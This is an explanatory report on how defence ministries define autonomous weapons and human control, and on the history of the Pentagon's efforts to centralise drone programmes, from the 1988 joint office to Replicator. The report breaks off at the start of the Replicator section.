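# How defence ministries organise autonomous weapons programmes and human control

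## What autonomous weapons are and which offices handle them

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once switched on, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. Engaging a target means using force against it, usually by firing at it or flying into it. Armed forces have had such weapons for decades, mainly to shoot down missiles and destroy radars. Drones and image-recognition software have brought the same ability to cheaper weapons. In February 2025, according to Ukrainian intelligence, Russia deployed the V2U, an autonomous loitering munition (a drone that circles over an area and then dives into its target). It can reportedly find, choose and attack a target with no radio link to an operator. The case appears in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, a July 2026 Just Security analysis.

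Defence ministries have to decide who designs, buys, tests, approves and commands autonomous weapons, and how much of each attack humans control. Definitions come first, because a weapon's category often determines which offices must examine it.

### Who selects and who engages

Most discussions start from the definitions in the US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), which officials cite as Directive 3000.09. The department sorts weapons mainly by whether the weapon or an operator selects the individual target or specific group of targets to attack. An autonomous weapon can do this itself once activated. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets or target groups that an operator has selected. The department counts an operator-supervised weapon as autonomous because it selects and engages targets itself, although its operator can step in and end an engagement before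 the damage becomes unacceptable.

Whether an officer has selected a target depends largely on the meaning of "specific target group". The term covers a particular formation of enemy tanks, but not a model of tank. An officer who sends a drone against the tank column on the north road has therefore selected a target, while one who sends it against any tank of that model in the valley has not.

Semi-autonomous weapons can still be highly automated. Their software may find and track possible targets, point them out to the operator, rank the ones the operator has chosen, time the shot and steer the final approach, as long as the operator chooses the targets.

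A warship's close-in gun is a radar-guided cannon that shoots down missiles in their last seconds of flight. When the crew sets it to automatic, the radar detects incoming objects, the computer works out which of them threaten the ship, and the gun aims and fires. In this mode the gun is an operator-supervised autonomous weapon, because it selects and engages targets without a sailor's approval, though a sailor at a console can stop it. If the crew sets it to track missiles but fire only when a sailor approves the target, the same gun is a semi-autonomous weapon.

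Israel's Harpy, in use since the early 1990s, is a munition that seeks out and attacks radars. Its operator decides when to launch it and where it will search. The munition flies over that area until its sensor detects the right kind of radar signal, then dives on the source. Because the operator chooses a place and a type of target but not the particular radar, the weapon is autonomous, or "arguably" so in Just Security's more careful wording. If the operator cannot call off the dive, the weapon is not operator-supervised either.

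Anti-radiation missiles, which also home in on radar signals, are harder to classify. *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Lundgren and Wood, 2026) lists them among the old weapons that the American definition covers. But when a pilot fires one at a radar site that scouts have already located, the pilot has selected the target, so that use appears semi-autonomous under the directive's wording.

The third weapon is a drone whose pilot marks a vehicle on a screen. Software then steers the drone into the vehicle, even if jamming cuts the link. The drone is semi-autonomous because the pilot selects the target and the software only completes the attack. Earlier versions of the Switchblade 600, an American loitering munition, had this kind of guidance. In Operation Spiderweb, Ukraine's drone raid on airfields deep inside Russia in June 2025, operators picked the final targets manually, while onboard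 software could keep a drone on course after it lost the signal.

This classification holds only while the drone stays with the target the pilot marked. Just Security gives the example of a brigade that launches a swarm of drones at a tank formation that aerial reconnaissance spotted 20 minutes earlier. By the time the swarm arrives, the tanks have scattered to find cover. It is unclear whether a person's selection of the formation still covers a lone tank that may once have belonged to it, and the department has not explained how narrowly an operator must define a group.

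### In, on and out of the loop

Journalists, scholars and manufacturers more often talk about a "loop", the cycle of observing, deciding and acting that ends in an attack. With a human "in the loop", the weapon cannot attack until a person has chosen or approved the target. With a human "on the loop", the weapon acts by itself while a person watches and can stop it. "Out of the loop" means that nobody can intervene after activation. These phrases correspond only roughly to semi-autonomous weapons, operator-supervised weapons and unsupervised autonomous weapons.

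One problem with terms like "in the loop" is that they suggest an attack involves a single decision, with one place for a person. Military planners commonly divide an attack into six steps: find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. Lundgren and Wood argue that a useful description has to state which of these steps are autonomous. Software that tracks a vehicle a soldier has already identified worries them much less than software that finds the vehicle and hands the tracking to a soldier, yet a person can be "in the loop" in both cases. A person can also be "in the loop" when using a decision-support system, which is software that finds, ranks or recommends targets for a person to approve. That approval may come after the software has done most of the work of identifying the target.

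The term "out of the loop" misleads in the opposite direction because it leaves out the people who acted earlier, such as whoever decided to launch the Harpy at that hour and over that area.

The phrases also often describe an order or a habit, although they sound like properties of a machine. The American company Anduril has marketed its Altius drones as having an operator "on the loop", and the drones can reportedly carry out a whole mission on their own. But in a 2023 interview, Anduril's chief executive said the operator still makes the final call on each target. Just Security concludes that forces run what could be an autonomous weapon as a semi-autonomous one. An outsider could not tell which it was by examining the drone alone. There is similar uncertainty about the Kargu-2, a Turkish drone that appeared in a 2021 UN report on the war in Libya. Some analysts concluded that it had attacked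 retreating forces autonomously, but its maker, STM, disputes this and says a human operator carries out its strikes.

Because phrases such as "human in the loop" settle so little, much of the policy debate has moved to "meaningful human control", the demand that people keep enough understanding of, influence over and responsibility for each use of force.

### Broad and narrow definitions

Lundgren and Wood call the American definition the "standard view" and find that the International Committee of the Red Cross and Human Rights Watch use much the same one. It is so broad that, read literally, it covers landmines. The Pentagon separately excludes these from Directive 3000.09, as it does cyber weapons and unarmed vehicles.

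By contrast, Britain's Ministry of Defence in 2017 reserved the word "autonomous" for systems able to understand "higher-level intent and direction". The same publication declared that Britain had no fully autonomous weapons and no intention of developing any. Close-in guns and radar-hunting munitions do not meet that definition, so the declaration barely constrained the ministry. In Lundgren and Wood's view, the ministry shaped the definition to serve a political aim. The ministry has since softened the definition.

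Since 2016 a UN group of governmental experts (the GGE on LAWS) has discussed lethal autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts particular kinds of arms. An earlier draft covered systems that can "select and engage" a target, and Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 4* describes a long dispute over the word "identify". By December 2025 the draft included the word, and the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025) characterises such a weapon as one that can "identify, select, and engage a target". If a weapon must do all three, each added verb gives a government another ground for arguing that the characterisation doesn't cover its own weapon.

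The group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026, according to a United Nations transcript of its chair's remarks to a preparatory committee. The agreed definition, which Lundgren and Wood quote, covers systems that can engage a target "in a way that results in loss of life". They still find it too broad, because when an interceptor destroys a missile, the debris can fall on a town and kill people. In November, governments agreed to keep talking but made no firm commitment to restrict the weapons, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). For now, each ministry applies its own definition.

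### One drone's way through a ministry

Suppose an army wants a small drone that can destroy enemy air-defence vehicles behind the front, where jamming cuts every radio link.

The idea usually comes from commanders in the field. A requirements staff, either in the army's headquarters or in the joint staff that serves all the military branches, turns it into a document specifying the drone's range, its weight and the targets it must be able to hit. In doing so, the staff may unintentionally decide whether the weapon is autonomous or semi-autonomous. If the drone must find vehicles without a link to its operator, it will be autonomous, because the operator can't select the targets. If it only has to finish an attack on a vehicle that the operator marked before the link failed, a semi-autonomous drone is enough.

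A research directorate or defence laboratory then pays for the recognition software and methods of testing it. At the Pentagon, the under secretary for research and engineering oversees these research priorities, including minimum reliability thresholds for autonomous functions.

Funding is decided separately. The army's planners include the drone in their budget request, the ministry's finance and programme-analysis staffs weigh it against everything else the forces want, and the legislature votes on the resulting budget. Once funds arrive, a programme office in the army or a national procurement agency manages the purchase, and a contracting office signs the contract with the supplier. A more senior official, the milestone decision authority, decides whether the programme may move to its next stage, for example from early technology work into formal development.

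Engineers first test whether the drone meets its specification. Soldiers then try it in realistic conditions, against opponents who jam it and set out decoys. Ministries commonly have an office outside the programme oversee these later trials, since the people who run a programme have reason to want it to pass. In the US Department of Defense, the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation does this. Testing continues after troops receive the drone, because a software change can alter how it behaves, and the department requires new tests after such changes.

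Military lawyers carry out a legal weapon review to check that forces can use the new weapon lawfully. Policy officials decide whether the ministry wants the weapon at all, even if it is lawful and works. In the United States, the version that finds its own targets would need senior review, which means approval by three top officials, but the version with a pilot who marks the target would not. The lawyers and the senior officials both review the autonomous version twice, before formal development and again before fielding.

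The army's schools write the tactics, train the operators and certify them. In war, the drone comes under an operational commander. In the American system, this is the head of a combatant command, who directs forces from all the services in a region or for a particular function. The commander may use the drone only in the ways it was tested and approved for. Letting the semi-autonomous version choose its own targets would require a new approval.

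By this point, close to a dozen offices have handled one small drone. If the navy has meanwhile taken a similar drone through its own offices, with no shared standards, data or plans, the result is siloed development.

### Four ways to divide the work

Ministries can organise these jobs in four main ways, which differ in the powers that leave the services.

| Power | Services run their own programmes | Central office coordinates | Central office controls money and purchases | Separate command or branch |
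|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical standards | Each service | Central office | Central office | Command or branch, often with a central office |
| Budget requests | Each service | Each service | Central office directs them | Command or branch, if the law allows |
| Milestones and contracts | Each service | Each service | Central office decides, services carry out | Command or branch, if the law allows |
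| Training and careers | Each service | Each service | Each service | Command or branch, or services on its instructions |
| Use in battle | Operational commanders | Operational commanders | Operational commanders | Command or branch |

In practice, ministries mix these forms. In July 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth left American drone programmes with the services and told them to move faster. Each had to set up units to spread small drones through the force and an independent programme office to buy drones quickly, according to *Hegseth calls for extensive reforms to Pentagon drone-buying practices*. A service can also centralise its own programmes. In August 2026 the Department of the Navy (2026) put the requirements, development and acquisition of its robotic systems under one manager, saying that years of fragmented practices had "dispersed accountability".

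A coordinating office writes standards and guidance, while the services keep the budgets and the contracts. Its influence depends on whether they follow what it writes, and someone has to check. In April 2026 Pentagon inspectors began to examine how far the services had carried out the policy of the department's task force against small drones, the subject of the Department of War Office of Inspector General's *Evaluation of the Military Services’ Implementation of Joint Interagency Task Force 401* (2026). (Department of War is the current government's name for the Department of Defense.)

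Hegseth made a much larger transfer on 29 June 2026, when the Department of War's *Establishment of the Direct Reporting Portfolio Manager for Unmanned Systems* (2026) gave a new manager control over money and purchases. The manager answers to the deputy secretary and, as Breaking Defense (2026) reported, takes over all ground vehicles, all small aircraft and almost all sea vehicles. For these programmes the manager acts as milestone decision authority, can change a service's budget request, and can tell the services' contracting offices to put drones first. The manager also sets technical and safety standards and may halt the fielding of any system as far as the law allows. The services still make the purchases, but at the manager's direction, and the deputy secretary settles budget disputes.

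Hegseth gave the manager control of some programmes but not of existing major weapons programmes, where the manager only coordinates on data, communications and interfaces. The under secretary for policy remains responsible for policy but must consult the manager on drone matters. The Department of War states that the manager's power to direct other organisations' staff does not cover the use of forces in operations.

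A separate command or branch combines buying weapons with training and fighting. The United States already has something close to this in Special Operations Command, which is a combatant command. Under Directive 3000.09, its head has the same duties for designing and testing autonomous weapons as the civilian heads of the Army, Navy and Air Force. The planned Autonomous Warfare Command would apply a similar idea to drones. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) describes a four-star headquarters with "service-like authorities", which is to reach initial capability by 1 October 2027. The command's planners also intend to direct the services on career fields for robotics, which the June memo did not address.

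A new combatant command of this kind needs a law as well as the defence secretary's approval. The planners have until the end of December 2026 to confer with Congress on the powers to buy weapons and act like a military service. They wrote that if Congress passes nothing, the secretary can delegate "available authorities", which would limit the command to powers the secretary already holds.

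## One office or several: the arguments and the record of earlier joint offices

Since 1988 the Pentagon has tried several times to put its drones under joint management. One office in the 1990s had much the same control over money and purchases that Hegseth gave a single manager in June 2026. The arguments have changed little. Supporters of a single office say separate programmes waste money and produce equipment that cannot work together. Opponents answer that each service knows best what it needs, and that central offices tend to deliver drones that no service wants to keep.

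Much of the evidence on both sides comes from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress.

### The case for one office

The first argument for a single office is that when two services each develop a similar drone, taxpayers pay for much of the same engineering twice. The best-known American case is the Army's Sky Warrior, a variant of the Air Force's Predator armed surveillance drone. The Army began the programme in 2005 with the contractor that already built the Predator, and the estimated development cost reached nearly $570 million. According to GAO's *Defense Acquisitions* (2009), the Army was allowed to skip the study that would have shown whether existing drones met its needs. The two services also had separate cameras for these drones, although one company made both and they were 80% alike.

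Drones that look alike can differ for good reasons. The Navy wanted a version of the Global Hawk, a large high-altitude surveillance drone, for use over the sea. It needed a radar that could pick out targets against moving water, and it needed stronger wings and de-icing equipment because it would change altitude often. GAO accepted these differences as necessary. The Army could also defend its separate camera, because it cost nearly $450,000 less per unit than the Air Force's. A single office that imposed the Air Force's camera would have removed a duplicate but raised the Army's costs. However, none of the ten programmes that GAO examined could produce a quantitative analysis to justify its own design, and nobody had measured the cost of the work that the services had duplicated.

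The second premise is that drones need common standards for data links, video and controls, so that a soldier can watch the video from a Navy drone or take over its camera. GAO reported that some drones could not easily exchange data even within one service. The first service to adopt a standard benefits little until others follow, so each has a reason to wait.

Opponents of consolidation say a ministry should set standards but leave purchasing to the services. Getting the services to comply is difficult. By 2009 the Pentagon had a drone task force and an Office of Unmanned Warfare to promote shared equipment, but their officials told GAO that they could neither make decisions nor allocate money. Seven of the ten programmes had signed agreements to cooperate. Most of these agreements were vague, and they often let a service depart from the common approach if it decided its requirements were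 unique.

Supporters also expect larger orders to lower prices. A factory that makes more of one drone spreads its fixed costs over more units, and its workers and suppliers get better at the job. This works only if the services accept the same design, because one contract can cover three small production runs if each service insists on its own wings, engine and radio.

The last premise is that a single manager can be held responsible. When three services buy drones that cannot communicate with each other, each programme manager may have met the requirement on paper, and no official below the top of the department has to answer for the result. Congress can question a single manager, and the secretary can dismiss one. That only helps if the manager has authority over the work they answer for. A manager who buys the drones but does not write the requirements or train the operators can blame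 the services for a failure, and the services can blame the manager. A single manager also has more to lose by admitting that the one chosen design does not work, which strengthens the case for independent testing.

### The case for several offices

Opponents first argue that a central office knows less than each service about how that service operates. The Army used enlisted soldiers to fly its drones and gave them point-and-click controls, while the Air Force used trained pilots with a stick and rudder. An office that buys for both has to overrule one of them or pay for two kinds of control station. Supporters reply that a central office can recruit officers from every service and let the services write the requirements. The services can also share a design without a central office. The Marine Corps adopted the Army's Shadow, a smaller surveillance drone, without changes because it judged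 it a complete solution. It bought the drones through the Army's contract and avoided more than $180 million in development costs. Army officials told GAO that this was mainly the work of programme office staff, not senior leaders.

A related argument is that a service's officers have little reason to defend a drone when budgets fall if they had no part in designing it. The service must find operators, spare parts, training and money for the drone every year. The counterargument is that services also neglect useful weapons that compete with their favourite programmes, so someone outside the services may have to start developing those weapons.

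The strongest theoretical support for several offices comes from scholars who study competition between the services. Harvey Sapolsky, a political scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, argued in a 1996 essay that defence planning improves most under "a very tight budget and a few smart rivals competing for budget share" (quoted in The Wilson Quarterly's *Let 'Em Fight*). Civilian leaders seldom know enough to challenge a united group of generals and admirals. But services competing for a mission reveal information about each other that they would withhold if they were cooperating, Sapolsky argues in *Turf battles*, a 2008 letter. Competition also gives civilians allies in uniform, whichever side they choose.

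Owen Coté, another scholar of military innovation, traced a case of rivalry between the services in the 1950s. President Eisenhower's strategy relied on nuclear bombers, and the Air Force's share of the defence budget rose to almost half. The Navy, desperate for a nuclear role, developed ballistic-missile submarines and a cheaper doctrine for using them, under which a fixed number of almost invulnerable submarines would replace an arms race in land-based missiles. *Bad Idea*, an essay from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington, recounts Coté's argument and adds that the rivalry later faded, as the services settled into fairly stable budget shares and stopped criticising one another's weapons in public. The essay compares them to firms that fix prices at the customer's expense.

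That comparison weakens the case for leaving drones with the services as they are. Rivalry helps only if somebody compares the results and moves money from the loser to the winner. Three services that each receive a steady share and build similar drones in private are not competing, so they duplicate spending without gaining the benefits of rivalry. The evidence that rivals provide can also be biased. Wood (2026), in *Competition and Shirking in the Provision of Defense*, expects the Army to argue for artillery and infantry even where a cruise missile could destroy the target more cheaply. The CSIS essay accepts that services are partisan, but likens the civilian leader to a judge who learns from the conflicting claims of the two sides.

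Supporters of one office can answer that it could also pay for rival designs, for example by hiring three companies, testing their drones against each other and buying the best. But those companies would all build to the same requirement. In Coté's example, the Navy questioned whether the country needed so many bombers, and an office that had already settled that question would have had no reason to pay for the alternative. *Interservice rivalries* (2020), from the Center for a New American Security, proposes a mixed arrangement in which the defence secretary sets the services an operational problem and gives extra money to those with the best solutions.

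Having several offices also limits the damage from a single bad choice. If every service uses the same data link and an enemy learns to jam it, they all lose their drones at once. Separate buying reduces this risk less than it seems to, because different drones may contain the same chips, navigation receivers or recognition software. Engineers can also repair a fault in every copy of a shared system with one update.

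### An illustrative calculation

An example with invented figures illustrates the two main arguments, cheaper production and rival designs. Three services each want 10,000 small attack drones. If a factory makes 10,000 of one design, they cost an average of $10,000 each.

Manufacturers often describe falling costs with a learning curve. On an 85% curve, every doubling of output cuts the unit cost to 85% of its previous level. If *C* is the cost at output *Q*, and *C*₀ the cost at the starting output *Q*₀, then

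*C* = *C*₀ × (*Q* / *Q*₀)^*b*, where *b* = log₂ 0.85 ≈ −0.234.

Tripling output from 10,000 to 30,000 drones multiplies the unit cost by 3^−0.234, or about 0.77, so each drone costs about $7,730 instead of $10,000. Three separate orders would cost $300 million and one combined order about $232 million, a saving of about $68 million.

Suppose each design has a 50% chance of working. An office that backs only one then has a 50% chance of success. If three teams work on different designs and their failures are independent, the chance that all three fail is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 12.5%, so the chance that at least one works is 87.5%.

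Failures are rarely independent. Suppose three designs each have a 50% chance of working, and there is a 25% chance of a problem that defeats all of them, such as a new jamming method or a faulty chip that every supplier uses. Each design must then have a two in three chance of working when there is no shared problem. Without a shared problem, all three fail one time in 27, so the overall chance that at least one works is 0.75 × 26/27, or about 72%. With a 40% chance of a shared problem, it falls to about 60%, and at 50% the second and third designs add nothing.

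One office could in principle get both advantages by paying for three prototypes and then ordering 30,000 of the winner. This would save the $68 million and keep whatever protection the rival designs gave during development, but it would lose the protection of having different drones in the field, where an enemy may find a weakness years after the competition ended. The office would also have to keep paying for the second and third prototypes even when the first looked promising and money was short.

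In real programmes, other costs can easily outweigh the savings from the learning curve. GAO compared early and later estimates for several drones whose planned numbers had grown. The third column below shows what an 85% learning curve alone would have produced.

| Drone | Planned number, early and later | Unit cost change on an 85% curve | Unit cost change that GAO reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predator | 48 to 320 | −36% | −41% |
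| Sky Warrior | 48 to 132 | −21% | −9% |
| Reaper | 33 to 118 | −26% | +32% |
| Shadow | 160 to 460 | −22% | +28% |

The Reaper, a larger successor to the Predator, became more expensive partly because the Air Force added missiles and a digital engine control. The Army had to alter the Shadow's airframe to fit a data link that Congress required. Four types of drone are too few to test a learning curve, but they show that a larger order guarantees savings only if the buyer does not change the design.

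### The joint drone office of 1988

The first American attempt at consolidation followed the failure of the Army's Aquila drone. The Army began the programme in 1979 to build a small aircraft that would let commanders see over the next hill. It then added a laser for guiding shells, night sensors and a jam-resistant radio link, but these did not suit such a small aircraft. In operational tests the Aquila met its requirements on 7 of 105 flights. The Army gave up in 1987 after spending more than $1 billion, according to a GAO director's testimony to Congress (Rodrigues 1997, *Unmanned Aerial Vehicles*).

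That year Congress moved drone money out of the services' budgets and into a single defence-wide account. In 1988 the Pentagon set up a joint office to manage drone programmes and prevent duplication. Its first head was Rear Admiral William Bowes, who also ran the joint cruise missile programme, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *On the Horizon*. GAO's *Unmanned Vehicles* (1988), an audit report, suggested that Congress go further and consider refusing money to new drone programmes that did not share as much equipment as was practical.

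The office did fund rival designs. GAO's *Unmanned Aerial Vehicles* (1992) describes how it hired two companies in September 1989 to build competing short-range drones. One company dropped out in June 1992 because it could not certify military users to operate its system safely, and the other won unopposed.

The winning drone, the Hunter, had to work in pairs at long range, with one aircraft relaying video from the other. It completed 4 of 11 relay flights in its 1992 user tests, and the system needed more transport aircraft than planners had allotted. The Pentagon still ordered seven systems for $171 million in early 1993. After several crashes, the Pentagon grounded the drones for months, and in January 1996 it let the contract expire. By then the expected cost of the full programme had risen from $1.2 billion to $2.1 billion.

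The Medium Range drone shows what can go wrong when two services share one aircraft. The Navy designed the airframe, and the Air Force designed the cameras and data link. The Navy needed a metal body that could resist corrosion and survive carrier operations, and wanted helicopters to recover the drone in mid-air. These features raised the price and reduced the range, speed and altitude that the Air Force wanted. The estimated cost of the Air Force's equipment grew from $164 million to $346 million, and the prototype did not fit in the space the Navy had left for it. The Pentagon cancelled the drone in October 1993.

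These failures do not show that the services would have done better alone. Rodrigues counted eight drone programmes since 1979 that together cost more than $2 billion, and only the Pioneer had become operational. The Navy had bought the Pioneer before the joint office existed, skipping the usual development phase, and then spent $50 million to bring it up to what it called a "minimum essential capability". Rodrigues blamed growing requirements and too little testing of complete systems, which caused trouble under both arrangements. Requirements may be more likely to grow under a joint office, because each service that joins a programme can add its own. GAO's *Unmanned Aerial Vehicles* (1999) later counted at least nine cancelled programmes since the Vietnam War, at a cost of $4 billion.

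### The Defense Airborne Reconnaissance Office

In November 1993 the Pentagon created the Defense Airborne Reconnaissance Office (DARO) because officials had concluded that a coordinating office without its own budget powers was too weak. DARO had authority over the development and purchase of all reconnaissance aircraft, crewed and uncrewed. It controlled a programme of about $2 billion, more than half of which came from the Air Force. The services kept only the right to operate what DARO bought. The 1988 office continued under DARO, and nobody settled how the two should divide their work.

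DARO's main success was the Predator. The idea came from the Joint Staff and civilian officials, who wanted a drone that could watch the wars in the former Yugoslavia for a day at a time. The services contributed almost nothing to the design, and Congress funded the programme directly. The contractor flew the first aircraft in July 1994, six months after winning the contract, and Predators were flying over Bosnia about a year later. The services probably would not have started the programme themselves, because the Predator was too large for the Army's usual needs and too slow for the Air Force's.

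The Predator needed an armed service to keep it in use. The Air Force had shown little interest until the drone proved itself in Bosnia and the Army seemed likely to get it. General Ronald Fogleman, the Air Force chief of staff, created a squadron for it before the Pentagon had decided who would run it. His officers took over a drone that was still close to a prototype. Pentagon testers had found its reliability, manuals and pilot training inadequate, and the squadron had to set up parts supply and maintenance procedures from scratch. The Predator therefore supports part of each side's case, because outsiders started it and an armed service with a budget and a career path for pilots made it last.

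DARO's other drones did less well. It never fielded the battlefield drone that was supposed to be its top priority. Its two high-altitude drones, the Global Hawk and the stealthy DarkStar, had to cost no more than $10 million each, a limit that many engineers considered impossible. The DarkStar crashed on its second flight in April 1996, and the Pentagon cancelled it in January 1999. The Global Hawk passed to the Air Force, which later ran up large costs.

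DARO closed in 1998, less than five years after it opened. The senior officials who created it had left, and the services resented losing their budgets. Its attempt to replace the U-2, a crewed spy plane with strong support in Congress, had also turned legislators against it. DARO could start programmes quickly because it controlled the money, but it depended on a few patrons, while the services could still rely on their units, retired officers and friends in Congress.

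Returning drones to a single service did not end their problems either. In a 2006 comparison, GAO found that the Air Force had managed the Predator and the Global Hawk differently. It improved the Predator in steps and developed a larger version in a separate programme. It began producing a larger Global Hawk before the technology was ready, and within a year engineers had authorised more than 2,000 changes to 1,400 drawings. The total cost per Global Hawk rose by 73% in five years, while that of the larger Predator rose by 11% in two. The Air Force ran both programmes, so the choice between one office and several cannot explain the difference.

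### The joint combat drone

In the early 2000s the Air Force and the Navy each worked on a jet-powered combat drone with the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA). FlightGlobal reported that the two projects were diverging. In October 2003 the Pentagon merged them into the Joint Unmanned Combat Air Systems programme, which kept two competing airframes, one from Boeing and one from Northrop Grumman, but planned a common operating system for both.

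GAO's audit report *Defense Acquisitions*, which examined the Air Force's earlier project, concluded that the merger into a joint programme could help if the Pentagon closed the gap between what it wanted and what it could pay for.

The programme had substantial money but no settled owner. The Department of Defense budgeted $354.8 million for it in fiscal 2005, and two U.S. Air Force budget lines together held about $305 million for 2006. DARPA ran it first, then handed it to a joint Air Force and Navy programme in fiscal 2006. In February 2006, the U.S. Air Force's *Exhibit R-2, RDT&E Budget Item Justification* (2006) announced its termination and the transfer of $1.83 billion, spread over the following five years, to a Navy budget line.

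The joint programme lasted 28 months. Boeing's earlier test aircraft had dropped an unarmed guided bomb, but the programme ended before either new design went through the operational assessments planned for 2007 to 2012. The Navy continued with a demonstration aircraft for carriers. In its 2006 defence review, the Pentagon separately called for a new land-based long-range strike capability.

In their testimony *Unmanned Aircraft Systems*, GAO directors Pickup and Sullivan (2006) said the frequent changes raised questions about the department's priorities, and worried that the benefits of joint development were at risk. The case illustrates the single point of failure that opponents of consolidation fear. Before the merger, cancelling one service's combat drone would have left the other's in place, but afterwards a single budget decision ended the shared programme, although the Pentagon chose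 to save the Navy's part.

### The Air Force's bid to manage larger drones

A ministry can also consolidate programmes by making one service the "executive agent", which buys and manages a type of equipment for all the others. The Air Force asked for this role for larger drones in 2005, and the Pentagon refused. In March 2007 the Air Force chief of staff, General Michael Moseley, asked again in a memo to the deputy defence secretary, Gordon England, and the senior military leaders. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Drone War* (2007) called the quarrel that followed "unusually nasty and public".

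The Air Force wanted to oversee the purchase and operation of drones that flew above about 3,500 feet. It cited the Army's decision to develop its own Predator derivative as its main evidence. Lieutenant General David Deptula told Congress that a single manager would streamline buying and make the drones more effective, according to the U.S. Air Force's *Air Force official testifies on UAV executive agent issue*. The other services feared they would receive drones that did not suit them. Army Secretary Pete Geren argued that control over drones belonged close to the individual soldier, Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Executive Agency Fallout* reported.

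Under the proposal, the Air Force would have decided how many drones to buy for the Army while competing with the Army for money, a weakness that a defence-wide office does not share. Even so, the council of senior officers that reviews military requirements leaned towards the Air Force, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine.

England rejected the bid in September 2007 and ordered a task force instead. Congress had been divided. The House had asked for a study of the executive-agent idea, and the Senate committee had called the Air Force's concern legitimate. But Government Executive's *Pentagon rejects Air Force bid to control UAV programs* (2007) reported that Senator Richard Shelby of Alabama, whose state housed the Army's drone centre, had helped insert language in a spending bill that would bar the Pentagon from taking away the Army's tactical drones.

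England also told the Army and the Air Force to combine the Sky Warrior and the Predator in one programme, with a single contract by October 2008. His order failed as a substitute for a central office. The services signed an agreement but kept separate programme offices and funding. They also resisted a narrower merger covering the equipment their drones carried to intercept enemy signals. In February 2009, after more than 15 months of work and a dozen meetings, they wrote that neither thought a joint programme for it made sense. The Air Force was already planning to stop buying Predators and switch entirely to the larger Reaper.

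GAO traced the failure to the budget process. Each service set its own priorities and wrote its own request, and the department reviewed the requests together only at the end, when changes were disruptive. GAO asked for a comprehensive analysis of what the drones could share, but the Pentagon said its task force had already done enough analysis. In January 2012 the Congressional Research Service, which advises legislators, still saw "great potential" for duplicated effort and noted that many people wanted central control of drone purchases, according to Military Times' *Air Force should lead in UAV development* (2013).

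### The office for roadside bombs

The Joint Improvised Explosive Device Defeat Organization (JIEDDO) is the largest recent example of a central office that the Pentagon created for an urgent technical problem, though it did not buy drones for the services. Improvised bombs were the leading threat to American troops in Iraq and Afghanistan. Until 2006 no single body had been responsible for coordinating the response, according to GAO's *Warfighter Support*. JIEDDO's task was to lead and coordinate all of the department's work against the bombs, but its primary role was to give money to the services, as William Solis, a GAO director, told Congress in 2009.

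Congress had appropriated more than $18 billion to JIEDDO by the time of GAO's *Warfighter Support* (2012). The services and other Pentagon offices ran their own projects alongside it, and the department bought mine-resistant vehicles separately, for billions more. Erwin's *Wasteful spending in the war against roadside bombs* reports that GAO counted 1,340 separate programmes and initiatives. According to the Center for Public Integrity's *Up in Arms*, the auditors could trace $4.8 billion of spending on them but called that figure too low because the department had not recorded many projects properly. The Pentagon had no complete list of the projects or the organisations that ran them.

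JIEDDO measured its own output, but in 2010 GAO found that the office had no reliable way to measure its overall effect on the bomb threat, Inside Defense reported. That effect was hard to measure because the number of attacks also depended on the course of the wars. The Pentagon later renamed and reorganised JIEDDO, and by 2018 its successor was part of the Defense Threat Reduction Agency.

JIEDDO had far more money than DARO but less control over the services. It could fund more projects, but it could not stop the services from running similar ones. Requiring the services to enter each project in a shared register before starting it would have cost little and addressed the duplication that auditors kept finding.

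### Fragmented command software today

The same dispute now extends to the software that connects drones, sensors and commanders, as Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande describe in CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* (2026). For years the Pentagon has pursued Combined Joint All-Domain Command and Control, under which any sensor could pass a target to any suitable weapon, whichever service owned it. In March 2026 Deputy Secretary Steve Feinberg in effect made the Maven Smart System, a program for intelligence and targeting, the basis of this effort.

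The services have continued to build their own systems on Maven or alongside it. The Marine Corps has its own Maven licence through Project Dynamis. The Navy has Project Overmatch, and the Air Force has the Advanced Battle Management System. The Army also holds a Maven contract, but in July 2025 it launched Next Generation Command and Control, for which Lockheed Martin and Anduril lead separate industry teams. Drone makers add to the number of systems, because each supplies control software designed for its own products.

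Bondar and Mande also question whether Maven is suited to directing thousands of drones. Its designers built it to show commanders where the enemy is, whereas directing drones on that scale means planning missions, keeping aircraft out of one another's way and assigning tasks in real time. In May 2026 the Army brought contractors to Fort Carson for Operation Jailbreak, an event to make their systems exchange data through open interfaces. Bondar and Mande call this a step in the right direction but only a patch.

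The case for central control is stronger for this software than for aircraft. A Navy drone may need different wings from an Army drone, but both can report their position in the same format. Another copy of a program costs very little, so the savings come more from writing shared connections once than from placing large orders. The risks are also greater, since a fault or a break-in could affect every service at once. A ministry could reduce these risks by owning the common data formats and interfaces and letting several companies supply the programs that use them.

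The two authors want the government to own a common system that works with any manufacturer's drones, and in mid-2026 they considered the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group the best home for it. Their main model, Ukraine's Delta system, grew out of a digital map that volunteers made for front-line soldiers. Delta supports their call for shared software but is weaker evidence for a central office in Washington, because its users shaped it before a ministry asked everyone else to adopt it.

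## How the Pentagon brought its drone programmes together, 2023 to 2026

The Pentagon's current attempt to bring its drone programmes together began in August 2023, when Deputy Defense Secretary Kathleen Hicks announced Replicator. It aimed to give the armed forces several thousand cheap autonomous drones, on land, at sea and in the air, within 18 to 24 months. Hicks argued that China's main advantage was its number of ships, missiles and people, and that the United States could answer with machines cheap enough to lose.

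### Replicator and its successor

Replicator was a coordinating effort, and Hicks promised to run it without a new bureaucracy. Her staff worked with the Defense Innovation Unit (DIU), the Pentagon's link to commercial technology firms. They picked drones that the services were already developing or buying, and found roughly $500 million a year to order them sooner and in larger numbers. They announced the Switchblade 600 first and Anduril's Altius-600 later.

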